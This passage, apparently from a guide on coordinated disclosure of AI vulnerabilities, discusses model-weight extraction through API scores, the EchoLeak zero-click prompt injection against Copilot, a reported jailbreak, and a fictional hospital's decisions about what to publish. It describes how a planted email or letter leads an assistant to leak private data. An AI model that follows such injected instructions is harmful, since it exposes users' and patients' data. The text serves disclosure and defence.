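The researchers published the attack in full after 90 days, when they considered it safe to do so. They wanted to warn people against using language models in privacy-sensitive products without extreme safeguards. Full publication was reasonable for ChatGPT, since the exploit had apparently stopped working on OpenAI's service. It would be riskier for a model that a hospital had trained on its own patients' records. Even the first test prompt could expose a real patient's information, so the team would need approval to use patient data before it started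 testing.

The case is a precedent for telling the developer before publishing, but its timetable is out of date. Publication came 140 days after the first sign of trouble, when the standard wait after a report was 90 days. Several organisations have since moved towards 30 days.

### Part of a production model

A language model gives a score to each of the tens of thousands of word pieces it could produce next. It calculates those scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and the length of that list shows how wide the model is. Carlini and colleagues collected the scores for many different prompts. Because all the scores came from the same short list, they varied in only a limited number of independent ways. Counting those ways gave the model's width. With *h* as the width and *Q* as a table of the collected scores:

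*h* ≥ rank(*Q*)

The rank is the number of independent ways the scores vary, and it reaches *h* once there are enough prompts. The researchers found that OpenAI's older ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20, they also recovered the final layer of both models, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that the method can't remove.

The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything from its models, checked the results with the company, and then deleted the data. OpenAI allowed them to publish the widths of its retired models. To keep the weights secure, they measured the widths of two GPT-3.5 models without extracting the final layers. OpenAI asked them not to publish those two widths, so readers have to trust the statement that OpenAI confirmed both measurements.

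The researchers also warned every service they knew to be vulnerable and several that might be. OpenAI and Google then changed their programming interfaces. Some possible defences restrict features that honest customers use, so a company has to decide how much usefulness to give up. The flaw was easier to limit than a jailbreak because the attack depended on particular interface settings. Another team found the same vulnerability independently, which suggests silence would not have kept it secret for long.

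Hale can take two lessons from this case. The researchers got permission before the risky step, and they decided separately whether to publish each piece of information instead of choosing between everything and nothing.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was similar to the hospital's planted letter, but it also sent the data out. An attacker emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could read the email, follow its hidden instructions, and put private data into a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically, without a click.

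Aim Security, the company that found the flaw, told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found more problems in May. Part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had finished its fix.

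Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Earlier publication would have shown attackers the method and left customers with little to do except stop using Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) concludes that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, which is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it.

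Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw still received a CVE number, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* labels the product as an exclusively hosted service. Vendors don't always play down their own flaws. Microsoft scored this one 9.3 out of 10 for severity, higher than the 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

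Fixing EchoLeak didn't solve the wider problem. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a similar Copilot flaw was reported in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. That attack needed the user to click a link. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products. OpenAI received a report of a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool the month EchoLeak became public, and fixed it in early August.

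Aim published detailed steps for the attack, including several ways around Microsoft's protections, while warning that other AI products might be vulnerable. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, hoped other vendors "will wake up". There is no evidence that attackers used the details against another product. But Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw. It could have described the design weakness and the defences without giving so many working variants of the attack.

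### A jailbreak reported in 2026

Researchers emailed Anthropic's user-safety address about the coded-text jailbreak in April 2026 and again on 20 May. They received no meaningful feedback and found no other way to report a jailbreak to the company. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the findings to the responsible teams.

The researchers wrote that they were holding back their findings to give the companies time. The paper is now public, so they probably wrote this when they submitted it for review. A disclosure statement should carry a date so readers can tell whether it still applies.

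Jailbreak cases are hard to close. Jailbreaks rarely qualify for explicit bounties and don't receive CVE numbers, and developers often say nothing about them in public. They usually lack a public record like the one that marked the end of the work on EchoLeak. The finder has to set an end date and test again, because the company may never announce a result.

Someone who finds a flaw can now cite more precedents and written policies than in 2023. But the 2026 researchers had less help from Anthropic than Nasr's team had from OpenAI three years earlier.

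### Confidentiality terms in bounties

In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written notice. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But the policy sets no maximum wait, whereas Anthropic plans to give other companies 30 or 45 days when it finds flaws in their software. A researcher could fairly ask for a similar limit.

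The policy has a useful term for flaws that also affect other services. Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to those services, and asks them to report separately to each affected organisation.

None of this clearly protects someone who reports a jailbreak, because the policy doesn't cover attacks on models. Its promise to acknowledge a report within three business days applies only to vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems.

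A private jailbreak bounty may require a non-disclosure agreement, which can make sense if participants are trying to get dangerous instructions out of an unreleased model. But if the agreement covers every prompt and result and has no end date, a participant who finds a successful attack may be unable to warn a competitor whose model is also vulnerable, or to tell users that the developer never fixed the problem.

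The person who approves releases should read a bounty's terms before any tester enters it. A red team can ask for an end date on confidentiality, permission to report the flaw to other affected developers, and the right to publish results without the input that triggers the flaw. If the developer refuses all three, the team should treat entering the bounty as a decision never to publish, and decide whether the payment and access justify it.

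### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by large AI developers. Its director, Meserole (2026), listed its members in June 2026 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed an information-sharing agreement, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary.

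The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. This is the Forum's own assessment, and outsiders can't check which flaws members fixed as a result.

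Private sharing suits a flaw that transfers between models and has no complete fix, because the six member companies can test a working attack without giving it to everyone else. But this leaves out nonmembers, including DeepSeek, the many smaller companies that build products on members' models, and people who download open weights. The researchers who contacted four developers in January 2026 reached DeepSeek by writing to it directly.

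Members may also share red-team results with governments, in briefings that Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes as voluntary and often informal. The Forum calls for clearer protections to encourage responsible sharing. These protections could help a cautious lawyer approve a warning, but they should not stop the person who found the flaw from reporting it elsewhere.

For the hospital, sharing the planted letter through the Forum would be a new release, so the developer needs Hale's approval first.

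### Whether secrecy protects users or companies

EchoLeak is the best evidence that secrecy can protect users. Microsoft needed about five months to fix the flaw, its first attempt was incomplete, and customers had no setting that would have stopped the attack. Publishing the method in April would have helped attackers much more than customers. The same reasoning applies to the planted letter as long as other products let the model act on it.

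That argument gets weaker once other people find the flaw, as they did with the ChatGPT trick and the model-extraction attack. It also depends on someone working on a fix. If the developer has stopped trying, secrecy leaves users exposed with no prospect of protection.

The evidence that secrecy protects companies is less direct. The clearest example is OpenAI's request to withhold the width of its GPT-3.5 models, which would have been useful to competitors but would not have exposed any customer's data. Carlini and colleagues note that companies cite both competition and safety as reasons to keep such details secret, because attackers can do more with a model they know more about. Secrecy also harms customers who buy a product without knowing about its unfixed flaws. In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) warned that without disclosure standards, companies decide for themselves how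 much to reveal about red-team results. She suggested sending the results and a record of fixes to a central body, which could check a company's claims without showing attackers the method.

None of the four cases proves that a company used its customers' safety as an excuse to hide embarrassment. Microsoft and OpenAI both let researchers publish serious flaws in their products. An approver doesn't need to guess at motives, because the information withheld to protect customers usually differs from the information withheld to avoid embarrassment. Keeping the planted lines secret protects patients, but hiding the fact that the assistant showed doctors the wrong patients' records would mainly protect the vendor.

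### The hospital's publication decision

Hale separately approved a warning to other hospitals, which received it on 3 March. All of them now run version 6.3. The hospital searched its older logs and found no hostile letters. Its lawyer has confirmed that the vendor contract allows publication, and Rao has extended the containment plan.

The vendor asks Hale to wait until the developer has finished. She refuses, because the vendor's customers are no longer at risk from this attack and other companies could use the lesson. She also turns down Colin Weir's request to include the letter in a conference paper. The vendor and the developer may correct factual errors in the draft, but they can't veto it.

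| Information | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong, and in which versions of the assistant | Publish | Hospitals can check whether the flaw affected them. |
| The result before the fix (31 of 50) and after it (0 of 300), with test dates | Publish | Readers can judge how well the fix works. |
| Advice to limit record access outside the model | Publish | Other companies can use it without seeing the attack. |
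| The fact that the model still sometimes follows hidden instructions | Publish | Readers might otherwise think that the developer has solved the problem. |
| The names of the model and its developer | Hold back | The developer is still warning customers whose products give the model access to records. |
| The planted lines and close variants | Hold back | They still work on the model. |
| Details about the two real patients | Never publish | Nobody needs them to understand the flaw. |

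Hale records the decision:

> I approve publishing version 5 of the Finding 7 statement on the hospital's website on 30 March 2027. It leaves out the planted lines, close variants, the names of the model and its developer, and all patient details. The developer may also send the planted lines to one security contact at each other member of the Frontier Model Forum, once Colin Weir has the contacts' names and I have approved them.
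>
> I will review what we left out on 24 June 2027. I will review it within one working day if attackers use the flaw or somebody else publishes it, and within five if the developer has warned all affected customers or retired the model.
>
> Frances Hale, medical director, 25 March 2027

Each item gets its own decision at the review. If the developer has warned its customers by June, Hale can publish the model's name and still hold back the letter. If the developer has stopped working on the problem, she should name the model anyway, because its other customers would then have to protect themselves. The planted lines stay private as long as they still work against products that people use, but Hale has to write down that reason again at each review and set the date of the next one.
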